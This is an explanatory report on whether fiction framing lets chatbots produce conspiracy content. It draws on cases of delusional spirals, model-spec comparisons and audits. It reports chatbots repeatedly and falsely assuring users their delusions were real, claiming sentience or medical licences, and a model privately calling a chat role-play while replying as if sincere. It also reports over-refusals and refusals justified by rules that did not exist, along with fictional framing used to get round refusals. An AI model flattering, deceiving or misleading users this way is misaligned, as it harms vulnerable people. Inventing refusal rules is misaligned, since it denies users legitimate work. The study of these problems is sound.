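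Visitors to the SCP website know from the site that its reports are invented, but the reports themselves, like *Report from Iron Mountain*, are written to look real. A chatbot can reproduce their style without the website that identifies them as fiction, so the text can lack a fictional frame even before anyone copies it.

The news reports on the case don't include Lewis's prompts. He didn't respond to Wilkins's request for comment, and the Daily Dot reports that he would not clarify what he meant. It is unknown whether he ever asked for fiction, or what ChatGPT said if he questioned it. Howard's explanation fits the screenshots, but nobody can confirm it without the full conversation.

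### Asking whether it is real

Users can ask a chatbot directly whether it is making something up. In two well-documented cases, this did not help much.

*ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes what happened to Micky Small, a screenwriter who used ChatGPT to develop her scripts. In spring 2025, it began telling her that she was 42,000 years old and had lived many lives. Small already believed in past lives, but she says that she never asked for role-play and that ChatGPT never backed down when she repeatedly asked whether its claims were real. It called itself Solara and gave her a time and place to meet her soulmate.

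Nobody came to the first meeting. When Small asked what had happened, ChatGPT stopped speaking as Solara and apologised for any suggestion that the meeting would really happen, which it said was "actually not true". Then, she says, it went back to being Solara and told her that the soulmate wasn't ready. Four weeks later, she went to a second meeting ChatGPT had arranged, and again nobody came. Because ChatGPT had contradicted its own correction, Small had no reliable way to tell when it was role-playing.

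Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. He spent 300 hours talking to it over the next three weeks and came to believe he had discovered a formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet. ChatGPT also told him at least one security agency was probably watching him. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it assured him that the work was real.

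Repeated reassurance can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a man gives his theory a 1% chance of being right. He expects an honest expert to call it sound 80% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. Each reassurance then multiplies his odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If he treats five reassurances as independent evidence:

odds after five reassurances = (1 ÷ 99) × 4⁵ ≈ 10 to 1

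He is now about 91% confident. But if the chatbot would have reassured him regardless, its answers were not evidence, and he should still be only 1% confident.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model of how flattery can lead even someone who follows the rules of probability to false beliefs. In the model, restricting the chatbot to factual statements reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. GPT-4o likewise remained somewhat persuasive about conspiracy theories when researchers told it to argue accurately.

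A second chatbot, Google's Gemini, finally helped Brooks. When he described the whole scenario to it, Gemini put the chance that it was true close to 0%. The New York Times later gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of his conversation with ChatGPT and had them write the next reply. Both replies encouraged him in much the same way as ChatGPT had. Gemini's sceptical answer to Brooks therefore probably depended on getting the whole story at once, from outside the conversation.

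ChatGPT can now carry information over from earlier chats, so opening a new chat may not end a role-play the way closing a book ends a story. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company was "focused on getting scenarios like role play right".

### When the conversation began as fiction

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. In the researchers' summaries, about four of the 19 histories start with fiction or role-play:

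- One user wrote a screenplay with the chatbot and had it play a recurring character. After it produced love letters, the user developed romantic feelings for it.
- Another wrote stories about cosmology and asked it to play a prophet. This user eventually identified the chatbot with one of the mystical beings in the texts.
- A third discussed science fiction with it, and came to think they were a character with supernatural powers whom others were watching.
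- The fourth engaged in repeated sexual role-play, during which the chatbot claimed that the user had built it a kind of consciousness.

At least two of these users had asked for the fiction themselves, so knowing that a text began as a story does not always prevent belief. But the beliefs were mostly about the chatbot or the user. None of the summaries describes someone who asked for a story about a secret plot and then came to believe the plot was real. By analogy, a user who role-plays the FEMA story might be more likely to come to believe that the engineer is real than that the camps exist.

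Beliefs about the chatbot can still become conspiracy theories. One user in the study thought that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide against it. The chatbot told another user that they were in danger because they had discovered something "they have worked very hard to suppress".

The other 15 histories began with something else, such as a discussion of physics or a request for career advice, so a conversation can go wrong without starting as fiction. The study can't show whether fiction raises the risk, because it includes nobody who wrote stories with a chatbot and came to no harm.

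Separating role-play from sincere belief was hard even for the researchers. They used an AI model to label the messages and revised its instructions many times to help it tell the two apart. Human readers checked 250 of the labels it had applied and agreed with about two-thirds. A chatbot has to make a similar judgement about its user during a conversation.

People can also confuse fiction with reality when they remember a role-play. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, includes accounts from users who had trouble telling memories of chats apart from ordinary memories. Source-monitoring theory predicts this kind of mistake. A role-player remembers taking part in a scene, and that memory may feel more like a personal experience than the memory of reading a book does.

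Feelings from role-play can carry over into real life without any false belief. Players of live role-playing games call this "bleed", and *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) discusses it in connection with the journalist Kevin Roose, who asked a chatbot how it might harm people. The conversation left him deeply unsettled, whether or not he thought of it as role-play.

### Character.AI's notice

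Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Throughout each conversation, it displays a notice telling users to treat what the characters say as fiction. The Verge (2024) reported in October that the company was rewording the disclaimer in each chat to make clear that users aren't talking to a real person.

That month, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In her 2025 testimony to the US Senate, Garcia said that a chatbot had presented itself to him as a romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a psychotherapist. In May 2025 a judge let the case proceed, finding that the companies had not yet shown that free-speech protections barred it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that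 the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no finding on whether the notice works.

According to the blog of SoftwareSeni, a software company, Pennsylvania brought an action in May 2026 over a Character.AI character called Emilie, who allegedly told an investigator that she was licensed to practise medicine in the state. Character.AI replied that user-created characters are fictional and meant for entertainment. The state argues that giving out a fake licence number and offering prescriptions goes well beyond fiction.

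No known experiment has compared Character.AI users who see the notice with users who don't. It is doubtful that the notice does much, because, like other fiction labels, it doesn't specify which claims to disbelieve, and the character can contradict it in every reply. Brooks saw the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" below a conversation in which ChatGPT kept telling him his discovery was real. Essig considers that line insufficient, and it had no detectable effect in the experiment with the article on trickle-down economics.

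Character.AI has since announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18. The company apparently no longer considers a notice enough for them, though lawsuits and publicity may also have influenced the decision.

### How common the problem is

Nobody knows what share of chatbot users have developed false beliefs in this way, because the available counts are drawn from people who reported harm. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had collected almost 300 cases by early 2026. In a separate review of psychiatrists' notes, researchers found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

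The largest recent survey, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), analysed 185 accounts, about half of them from relatives, partners and others who knew the user. The researchers classed 102 as involving delusions. The most common theme was the belief that the AI was conscious (46%), followed by religion (18%), mystical ideas about technology (17%) and scientific or pseudoscientific discoveries (16%).

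People who role-played with a chatbot without ill effects had no reason to answer the survey, so its figure of 102 in 185 can't be taken as the rate of delusion among chatbot users. ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Among so many people, some would develop delusions in any given month even if chatbots had no effect.

Someone whose beliefs are already changing may spend more time with a chatbot as a result, which makes it harder to tell whether long conversations cause delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that earlier research had not ruled out that users would have followed much the same course whatever the chatbot said. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, thinks AI can start a downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

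### Replaying real conversations to newer models

How models respond to such users is easier to test. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 of the logs and had other models write the chatbot's next reply. An AI judge then looked for delusion-linked content, such as endorsing an impossible belief or claiming to be sentient:

| Source of the replies | Replies with delusion-linked content |
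|---|---|
| Original chatbot (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

The researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so that chatbot's figure is bound to be high. The rerun of GPT-4o is a fairer comparison, and GPT-5.4 did much better than the rerun. All these models now have successors.

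The researchers estimate that each extra 100 messages of earlier conversation raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusion-linked replies by about 4 percentage points, even after controlling for how often the earlier replies had contained such content. A test that uses only a short exchange will therefore underestimate the problem.

The most direct evidence about fictional framing comes from Qwen3.5, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it replies. In that reasoning, it often justified harmful replies by describing the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. In one example, a user wanted to travel the world telling people how the AI had come into being and urging them to honour their own AI's autonomy. The model wrote in its reasoning that the exchange was "roleplay" and that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense". In its reply, it called the user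 "my love" and wrote that this was the mission it had been born for.

In this example, the fictional frame appears in the model's reasoning but not in the published part of its reply. The researchers give only a few examples, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

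## What AI companies' rules say about conspiracy fiction

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all allow some fiction that they would object to if it were presented as fact, but none of them allows everything a user frames as creative writing. Their rules depend on the subject, the user's purpose and sometimes whether the user discloses that the text is invented. Anthropic bans some conspiratorial narratives by name but doesn't say whether the ban covers fiction.

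### Rules for users and rules for models

AI companies publish two kinds of rules. Usage policies apply to the people who use a model, and a company can suspend users who break them. Model specifications describe how a company wants the model to behave. Developers around the world have begun to publish these specifications, with little independent guidance on how to write them (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, 2026). OpenAI calls its Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Anthropic's specification is its constitution for Claude.

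The distinction matters because a model has access to the request but not to what the user later does with the text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the company's usage policies prohibit some things, such as spamming, that the Spec doesn't specifically address. These violations concern "how content is used after it is generated", so OpenAI deals with them mainly outside the model, for example by monitoring for unusual activity. Someone who requests the FEMA story and posts the engineer's speech as real testimony could break a usage policy even if the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

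Models also don't always meet their specifications. In *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average for following Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% for following OpenAI's Spec. GPT-4.1 did worse on some individual rules, including the one on political manipulation. Both models are now old, but OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" its latest Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

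### Anthropic

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. Its disinformation section forbids users to create, spread or amplify "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group, individual, or entity". FEMA is an entity, so the rule could cover the FEMA story. It would not cover the same story about an invented agency, but that version could still make readers more suspicious of real agencies, as *Wag the Dog* did with an invented war.

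Anthropic doesn't define "meant to target", which could refer to the user's aim or to the content of the narrative. If it refers to the aim, a campaigner trying to discredit FEMA breaks the rule, but a novelist who makes FEMA the villain doesn't. If it refers to the content, the rule prohibits any story that accuses a real organisation, including a screenplay like *JFK*. The first reading seems more likely, because the second would rule out a large share of political thrillers.

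#### Where the policy mentions fiction

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions fiction in two places. The rule against impersonating real people or using fake personas to mislead an audience ends, "This does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction." The rule against sexualising minors also applies "in fictional settings".

These two passages suggest opposite readings of the conspiracy rule, and the text alone doesn't settle which is right. Anthropic exempted fiction from the impersonation rule, so the lack of an exemption in the conspiracy rule could mean that it covers fiction. But Anthropic also stated that the rule on minors covers fiction, so the lack of such a statement in the conspiracy rule could mean that it doesn't.

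A neighbouring rule bans "deceptive or misleading information" about organisations and events. Readers who know that the FEMA story is invented may still come away with false beliefs about the world, as readers did in the planted-fact experiments. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a story with that effect counts as misleading.

The format of the fiction can matter too. Anthropic's rules on fraud forbid users to create falsified government documents, with no stated exemption for fiction. A user who asks for the secret memo from the engineer's filing cabinet, in the style of *Report from Iron Mountain*, may therefore be more likely to break the rules than one who asks for a scene with dialogue.

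#### What changed in 2026

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, under the heading "Do Not Spread Misinformation", banned users from creating *and* disseminating misleading information about a group, entity or person. The current rule has "or" in place of "and", so creating the text can be a violation even if nobody else reads it. The heading now refers to disinformation, which usually means deliberate falsehoods. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, so the company may not have intended to change what it bans.

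Anthropic also gathered its rules on deceptive campaigns into a new section, after state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Users may not create fake personas to mislead people about where a message comes from. Anyone who posts the engineer's speech as the words of a real whistleblower would break this rule, whatever they told Claude when asking for the story.

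Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, also reports that the new version no longer treats automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use. Under the previous version, a person had to review such content, and the publisher had to disclose that AI was used, but not that the text was fiction.

The other change concerns enforcement. Anthropic used to reserve the right to act if it learned of a violation, and it can now act if it suspects one. It has also added warnings to its list of possible responses. Under the policy, a blocked output is not in itself evidence of a violation, so a user whose request for a story is blocked has not necessarily broken the rules.

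#### The constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on specific bans. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. The version published in January 2026 applies its honesty standards to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it plays a character in a role-play the user has set up. It also asks Claude to weigh the value of creative work against the harm someone could do with it. Under this approach, Claude doesn't have to believe the engineer's speech to write it, but it should consider whether the speech could do harm.

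### Google

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, dated 17 December 2024 and unchanged as of November 2025, does not mention conspiracy theories. Its section on misinformation lists five kinds of activity, four of which are violations only if the user does them "in order to deceive". The activity closest to conspiracy content is making misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes".

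The policy clearly distinguishes a user who wants the FEMA story to read on a train from one who plans to post it as testimony, because only the second is trying to deceive anyone. But the two may send the same request, so the model has no reliable way to tell them apart.

Google also has the broadest exception of the three companies. It "may make exceptions" to any of its rules for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harm. An artistic work wouldn't also have to benefit the public. But "may" leaves the decision to Google, so a user can't know in advance whether a particular thriller qualifies.

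### OpenAI

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the spec around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to what people intend. Constantin reports that most of the spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz compared the new spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the strictest prohibitions unchanged.

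OpenAI's October 2025 version treated creative work differently under different rules. It barred models from producing erotica or extreme gore unless an artistic, scientific, historical, news or other context made it appropriate. The stricter rule against content that praises or aids violent extremism allowed factual or critical discussion in contexts such as news reporting, history and education, but did not list art.

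One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a pamphlet to convince young people to join the terrorist group ISIS. In the reply that OpenAI marks as wrong, the model calls ISIS brutal, states that it doesn't endorse the group's views and then writes the pamphlet. OpenAI comments that the content is "disallowed, even with a disclaimer". The example shows that OpenAI doesn't think a disclaimer makes every text acceptable, but it doesn't settle what a model should do if a recruiter in a novel makes the same appeal. In another example, the model should refuse outright to write a story about a teenager having sex with a teacher.

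The October 2025 version favoured helping with requests that no such rule covers. Models were to assume good intentions and never to ask about a user's intent when deciding whether to refuse. A model following this guidance wouldn't ask why someone wanted the FEMA story, and would write it unless another rule prohibited it.

#### Stepping out of a story

In an example from the same version, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI prefers the reply that some people believe in her and some don't. It marks a plain "no" as a mistake, because the user could be a parent with a child listening.

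That would be a bad example to follow when answering "Are the camps real?" during a role-play. "Some people believe in them and some don't" is true but suggests that the evidence is evenly balanced. OpenAI had a separate rule against encouraging delusions. Users could not override that rule, and it would be the better guide if the user seemed to be asking sincerely.

### The rules compared

The OpenAI row covers the October 2025 Model Spec, and the other two cover usage policies.

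| Company | Is conspiracy content named? | Is fiction exempt? | Does the exemption depend on purpose or harm? | Who must label the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, if "meant to target" someone | Explicitly only from the rule on impersonation and fake personas | It depends on clear disclosure | The user |
| Google | No | Sometimes, at Google's discretion | Artistic reasons can be enough; most misinformation rules already require intent to deceive | The user, when impersonating someone |
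| OpenAI | Not in the rules on extremism or hate | Artistic contexts can justify erotica and gore | It depends on whether the context makes the content appropriate | The model, when it quotes hateful propaganda |

Google comes closest to a general exception for art, but does not promise to apply it. A chatbot can write the FEMA story mostly because none of these companies clearly prohibits a story that accuses a real agency, provided the user does not plan to deceive anyone with it.

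Anthropic and Google also forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards. Someone who adds "it's for a novel" only because the model refused the first request may be breaking that rule too, though to enforce it, the company would have to find out that there is no novel.

The companies also differ on who labels the content. In OpenAI's example of a user who asks to see a piece of antisemitic propaganda, the model identifies the quotation as propaganda and explains why it is harmful. Anthropic and Google leave disclosure to the user. A usage policy can require the person who requested a story to label it, but it doesn't bind a stranger who copies the story from a website and removes the label. Whether this division of responsibility is sensible depends on how easily people can misuse the exception.

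### How chatbots answer questions about conspiracy theories

*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) tested how chatbots respond to questions about conspiracy theories. In November 2024, the researchers put scripted questions to six systems: two versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity and Grok-2 Mini. They tested Grok in both its normal mode and a joking "Fun Mode".

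The questions covered nine theories. Five were well known, such as the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, and four were about recent news, such as the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. The researchers wrote as a "casually curious" person. Some questions were neutral, and others assumed the theory was true ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?"). The researchers then classified the roughly 630 answers by features such as whether the chatbot gave facts against the theory or treated both sides as equally credible.

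Most of the chatbots described the theory, identified it as a conspiracy theory and gave facts against it. Perplexity did this most consistently. Gemini often avoided the subject and gave a stock reply to 36 questions, mostly on politics. The chatbots countered the theory about as often when the questions were leading (78% of answers) as when they were neutral (73%).

#### Differences between theories

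The Kennedy assassination was the main exception. All the chatbots described the theories about it at length, and tended to treat several explanations as possible and encourage further investigation. FitzGerald and colleagues think this probably reflects real open questions about the case. They still consider it a mistake to treat these theories as harmless, because people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others. The first belief may not cause the rest, though, since a general distrust of authority could lead to all of them.

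The chatbots expressed the most disapproval of racist theories, such as the claim that elites are deliberately replacing white people. The researchers conclude that companies design their safeguards selectively, partly to avoid being seen as racist. But two people classifying the same answers agreed less often about disapproval than about any other feature, so this is one of the weaker findings. The researchers also couldn't see how the companies built their systems, and chatbots may rebut claims about 9/11 well only because they learned from many articles that rebut them.

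If the safeguards do depend on the topic, they will work worst against new accusations. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend that chatbots learn to recognise conspiratorial ways of asking questions instead of relying on a list of known theories. This would help with new rumours, but a request for fiction may not contain a conspiratorial question.

#### What the audit can tell us about fiction

The researchers asked only for information, not stories, so their results can't show whether a fictional frame changes what a chatbot will write. They also asked no follow-up questions, and all the models they tested are now out of date.

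The closest comparison is between Grok's two modes. In normal mode, Grok-2 Mini often gave facts against a theory but also tended to present both sides. In Fun Mode, it presented both sides more consistently, often played down concerns about the theory and usually took no position. When asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it joked that there was "evidence of smoke" but that someone might just be burning toast. The change of tone evidently made the same model's answers less careful about facts. The comparison is limited, though, because the company designed Fun Mode to be "edgy", and a user who asks for a short story isn't asking for edginess.

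Newer models can also behave very differently when someone asks them to persuade instead of inform. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always argued for a conspiracy theory when told to, while GPT-5.2 usually didn't. So how a chatbot answers someone who is curious about a theory doesn't reliably predict what it will write for someone who wants the case for it, whether as fiction or not.

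## Whether the creative-writing exception is a loophole

The creative-writing exception is a serious loophole when a user asks for a "story" that is really an argument against real people, but only a minor one when the user wants a novel. A model can tell many of these requests apart by considering the text it would have to write, although users will find its judgments harder to predict than a simple rule.

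### What counts as a loophole

People can abuse almost any exception, so the possibility of abuse doesn't make this one a loophole. It is a loophole if both of these are true:

1. The fictional frame gets a model to write text that it would otherwise refuse to write.
2. That text persuades people about as well as the refused version would have.

The creative-writing exception is a loophole only if the model would have refused to write the plain article and the resulting story persuades at least some readers.

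Fictional framing can change what a model will write, but how much depends on the model and the subject. It can't raise compliance by more than the share of plain requests the model refuses. When Costello and colleagues told models to argue for conspiracy theories as fact, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to in 97% of conversations, so a fictional frame could have raised that rate by at most 3 percentage points. GPT-5.2 tried to in 21%, so a fictional frame could have raised its rate by up to 79 points.

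Many models have produced conspiracy content without a fictional frame. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) reports that leading models would argue for harmful claims, including conspiracy theories, "when simply asked to do so". According to *Beyond Belief* (2026), direct requests for false narratives produced text about as credible as the text produced by more elaborate instructions.

Someone whose request is refused can also switch to a model that anyone can download and run. The ADL (Anti-Defamation League), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 such models for *The Safety Divide* and found that none refused a prompt about an antisemitic trope of global conspiracy. This finding apparently excludes one model that refused nearly everything. An answer isn't necessarily propaganda, since a model can explain what is wrong with the trope.

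The creative-writing exception matters more as other safeguards improve. If a model already writes conspiracy content without a fictional frame, ending the exception would inconvenience novelists and barely affect people who misuse the model. But once a company trains its model to refuse those direct requests, the exception becomes one of the few remaining ways to get the text.

### How much protection a frame gives

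The second condition depends on how many readers see the frame and how much it affects them. Suppose a text without a frame shifts readers' beliefs by an average of e points. A share q of readers see the frame, and the text's effect on them is r times as large. If r is 0, the frame removes the whole effect, and if r is 1, it does nothing. The average shift across all readers is then:

average shift = q × re + (1 − q) × e = e(qr + 1 − q)

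With e at 12 points on a 100-point scale, the formula gives:

| Share who see the frame (q) | Effect on those who see it (r) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 points |
| Any | 1 | 12 points |

These values are illustrative. The 12 points are roughly how far GPT-4o moved undecided people in conversations, not stories. If a story moved readers by only 4 points, every figure in the last column would be a third as large.

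The frame reduces the average shift by eq(1 − r), so a label achieves nothing unless readers see it and it works on those who do. Readers who skim past the label count as not having seen it, and some of the students in Green and Brock's experiments may have done this.

Research on fiction labels gives a rough idea of r. In Appel and Maleckar's experiment with the murder story, the data fit any value from about 0.67 to well above 1. If r were about 0.67, the most protective value in that range, and 90% of readers saw the label, the average shift would still be 8.4 points.

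A label can't prevent deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to pass off the FEMA engineer's speech as real testimony will remove the label before posting it. That makes q zero for everyone who sees the post, so the average shift is the full 12 points whatever the value of r.

The average also doesn't measure how many people a story reaches. A labelled story that shifts the beliefs of 100,000 people by 1.2 points each causes ten times as much total change as an unlabelled one that shifts those of 1,000 people by 12 points each.

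### Four requests

Four features help to show how much a particular request could be misused:

- whether the text accuses real people or organisations
- whether it offers claims as evidence about the real world
- how easily someone could detach the persuasive part from the fiction
- how many separate texts the user wants

The table applies them to four requests that a user might describe as creative writing.

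| Request | Real target | Claims offered as evidence | Ease of detachment | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thriller about an invented agency | None | Mostly about the invented world | Low | One text |
| A believer's speech in a novel, which other characters answer | Often | Some, with replies | Moderate | One text |
| A "story" that is only an argument against a real group | Yes | Nearly all of it | High | One text |
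| Many first-person posts "in character" | Usually | Yes, as personal testimony | Nothing to detach | Many texts |

#### A thriller about an invented agency

The thriller is the easiest request to allow. A passage proving that the fictional Bureau of Continuity runs secret camps is no use to someone who wants to accuse FEMA, unless they rewrite it.

The thriller could still make readers more suspicious of government in general, as *Wag the Dog* seems to have done. Similarly, Costello and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that people whom a model had persuaded to believe one conspiracy theory became more inclined to believe others that the conversation had not covered. But a model that refused every story that might have this effect would have to refuse most political thrillers.

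#### A speech that other characters answer

The FEMA story belongs here if the daughter has good replies. It names a real agency, and someone could copy the engineer's speech without her answers. This is easy if the speech is a page-long monologue, but harder if she interrupts every few lines, because an excerpt will then usually include some of her objections or need careful editing.

A novelist may have good reason to want the monologue, because a character who believes in a conspiracy has to be convincing. Otherwise readers won't understand why anyone would follow him. The speech alone is therefore a poor reason to refuse. It matters more whether the rest of the novel gives readers any basis for judging him.

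#### An argument with a fictional label

The creative-writing exception is most clearly a loophole when a "story" has one character, no events and three pages arguing that a real religious or ethnic group secretly controls the banks. Without its opening line, "Professor Hale cleared his throat", the story would be a pamphlet. A model that refuses to write the pamphlet but agrees to write the story would produce the same words, which would persuade people just as well.

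This user gets the accusation already written, whereas the forger of the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* had to rewrite a satire to produce one.

#### Many posts in character

A hundred short posts, each by a different "witness" claiming to have seen the camps, might contain nothing worse than the engineer's speech. But readers who see so many apparently independent accounts will think the claim has more support than it does, and the posts carry no fictional frame because the user wants them to look real. Anthropic's policy forbids deceiving people about "how widely a view is held".

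Some novels contain invented forum threads, and a writer might need a dozen posts for a chapter. The request looks less like creative writing if the posts have no connection to any plot and the user wants each one ready to publish separately.

### Possible rules

#### Allow all fiction

The simplest rule is for the AI to write anything the user calls fiction. Supporters of this rule can argue that refusing a novelist prevents little, since people wrote *JFK* and *Report from Iron Mountain* without AI. Some suspicions also turn out to be right, as those about Watergate did, and fiction lets writers explore them without accusing anyone before there is enough evidence.

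Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), researchers at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, make the fullest case for broad permission in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. They argue that companies' limits disadvantage people who use chatbots to learn, work or make art. They also note that a chatbot shows its output only to the person who asked for it, whereas a social media post goes straight to the public, so they find it odd that AI companies' rules seem stricter than social media platforms' rules.

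Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) assessed the rules of eight companies against international human rights law, which doesn't bind private companies, though several of the eight say they respect it. Under that law, freedom of expression covers satire, parody and mistaken accounts of events, and falsehood alone doesn't justify restricting a text. A restriction needs clear wording, a legitimate aim such as protecting someone's reputation, and the least intrusive method that works. None of the companies with disinformation rules explained what specific harm those rules as a whole were meant to prevent.

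In an article on the website of FIRE, an American free-speech group, researchers from the same think tank warn that cutting people off from challenging ideas "risk[s] limiting human creativity". PEN America, which represents writers, is harder to place on one side because its white paper, *Speech in the Machine* (2023), treats both censorship and disinformation as threats to free expression that AI could make worse. According to PEN America's description of the paper, AI also offers opportunities for new kinds of creative work.

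The argument about private output is strong for someone who reads the FEMA story on a train, but much weaker for the hundred posts, because the user requested them in order to publish them. The argument that people can write such things themselves depends on scale. A competent writer can produce one persuasive speech in an afternoon, but would need much longer to invent a hundred witnesses with different voices.

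#### Refuse the theme

The opposite rule is to refuse stories about conspiracies, or at least those involving real groups. One reason to consider this, from the ADL's work, is that some accusations have a long history of leading to violence. ADL researchers counted openings such as "In fiction/roleplay..." as a sign that a model was evading its own safety rules.

The ADL's method also shows the problem with judging text by its wording. Its software searched for words such as "murder", "weapon" and "bomb", which appear in most thrillers. The ADL also had people review responses, and it acknowledges that keyword searches can miss context. It also warns that refusing almost everything inflates a model's safety score, which is partly why one OpenAI model scored 99 out of 100.

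Other tests show how broad refusals can block political criticism and satire. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models in March 2026 for political material about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests for critical protest flyers and satirical poems about authorities in places such as Chile and Britain, and 34% in places that punish such criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. PBS News' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude would write a pamphlet against King Charles III but not one against Thailand's king.

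The Board couldn't tell what caused the difference, and it tested the underlying models with some outside filters turned off, not the chatbots most people use. Still, the pattern is a serious problem for a ban on the theme. Where the press isn't free, a story about officials secretly stealing public money may be one of the few ways to discuss it. A model that refused all plots involving real governments would be least useful to people whose governments are very secretive.

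Filters can also block fiction by mistake. According to *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tested AI tools for designing interactive stories, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts because its filter misclassified them as dangerous requests about computer security. An OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Neither case involved a conspiracy theory, but a filter that blocks a harmless puzzle may also block political satire.

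Refusals on controversial subjects have become less common. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that Anthropic's model accepted 73% of their requests in 2025, compared with 36% for an earlier model in 2024. For Google, the acceptance rate rose from 46% to 91%. The later test used more prompts, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

#### Require accuracy about real people and events

One possible rule would let a model write any plot as long as everything about real people and events was true. In conversations, an instruction to argue accurately cut GPT-4o's persuasive effect by about two-thirds. Applied strictly to fiction, though, the rule would forbid *JFK*, alternate history, and any thriller in which a real agency does something it never did.

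A narrower version of the exception would let characters believe and say false things but stop the model from inventing evidence about real people. The engineer could claim to have seen the camps, because he and his memory are both fictional, but he couldn't quote a made-up memo by the real head of FEMA. This would restrict most novelists little and make the speech less useful as propaganda, although some satire depends on invented quotations of this kind.

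Even a perfectly enforced accuracy rule would allow paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. To catch it, a model has to check what the whole text implies as well as whether each sentence is true.

#### Add a notice

A notice is easy to add and doesn't change the story. Based on the experiments on labels and corrections, it should come after the FEMA story and explain that there is no evidence for the camps, instead of just calling the text fiction.

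In the formula, such a note should lower r, but only for readers who see it. It would help a user who half-believes the rumour or a friend who receives the whole story, but it would not hinder someone who plans to publish the speech alone. *Report from Iron Mountain* showed that even an honest author's disclosure may get separated from the text.

Notices also weaken satire by explaining the joke, and a novelist doesn't need the same reminder after every scene. It makes more sense to add a notice only when a story makes a specific false accusation against a real target and could pass for fact.

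#### Judge the features of the text

The remaining option is to consider the four features together. The model would readily write the thriller and the novel, perhaps weaving the replies into the believer's speech in the novel. It would decline to write the argument against a real group as it stands, or the hundred posts unless they clearly belonged to a larger work.

This option does the least damage to ordinary fiction while closing the clearest loopholes, but it relies on judgment, so two users with similar requests may get different answers without knowing why. The Oversight Board found that models sometimes justified a refusal by citing a rule that apparently didn't exist. When asked about Xi Jinping, some said they couldn't criticise named world leaders, but then criticised Donald Trump. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing the features that count against a request, with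 examples. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues criticise existing rules for lacking this kind of detail.

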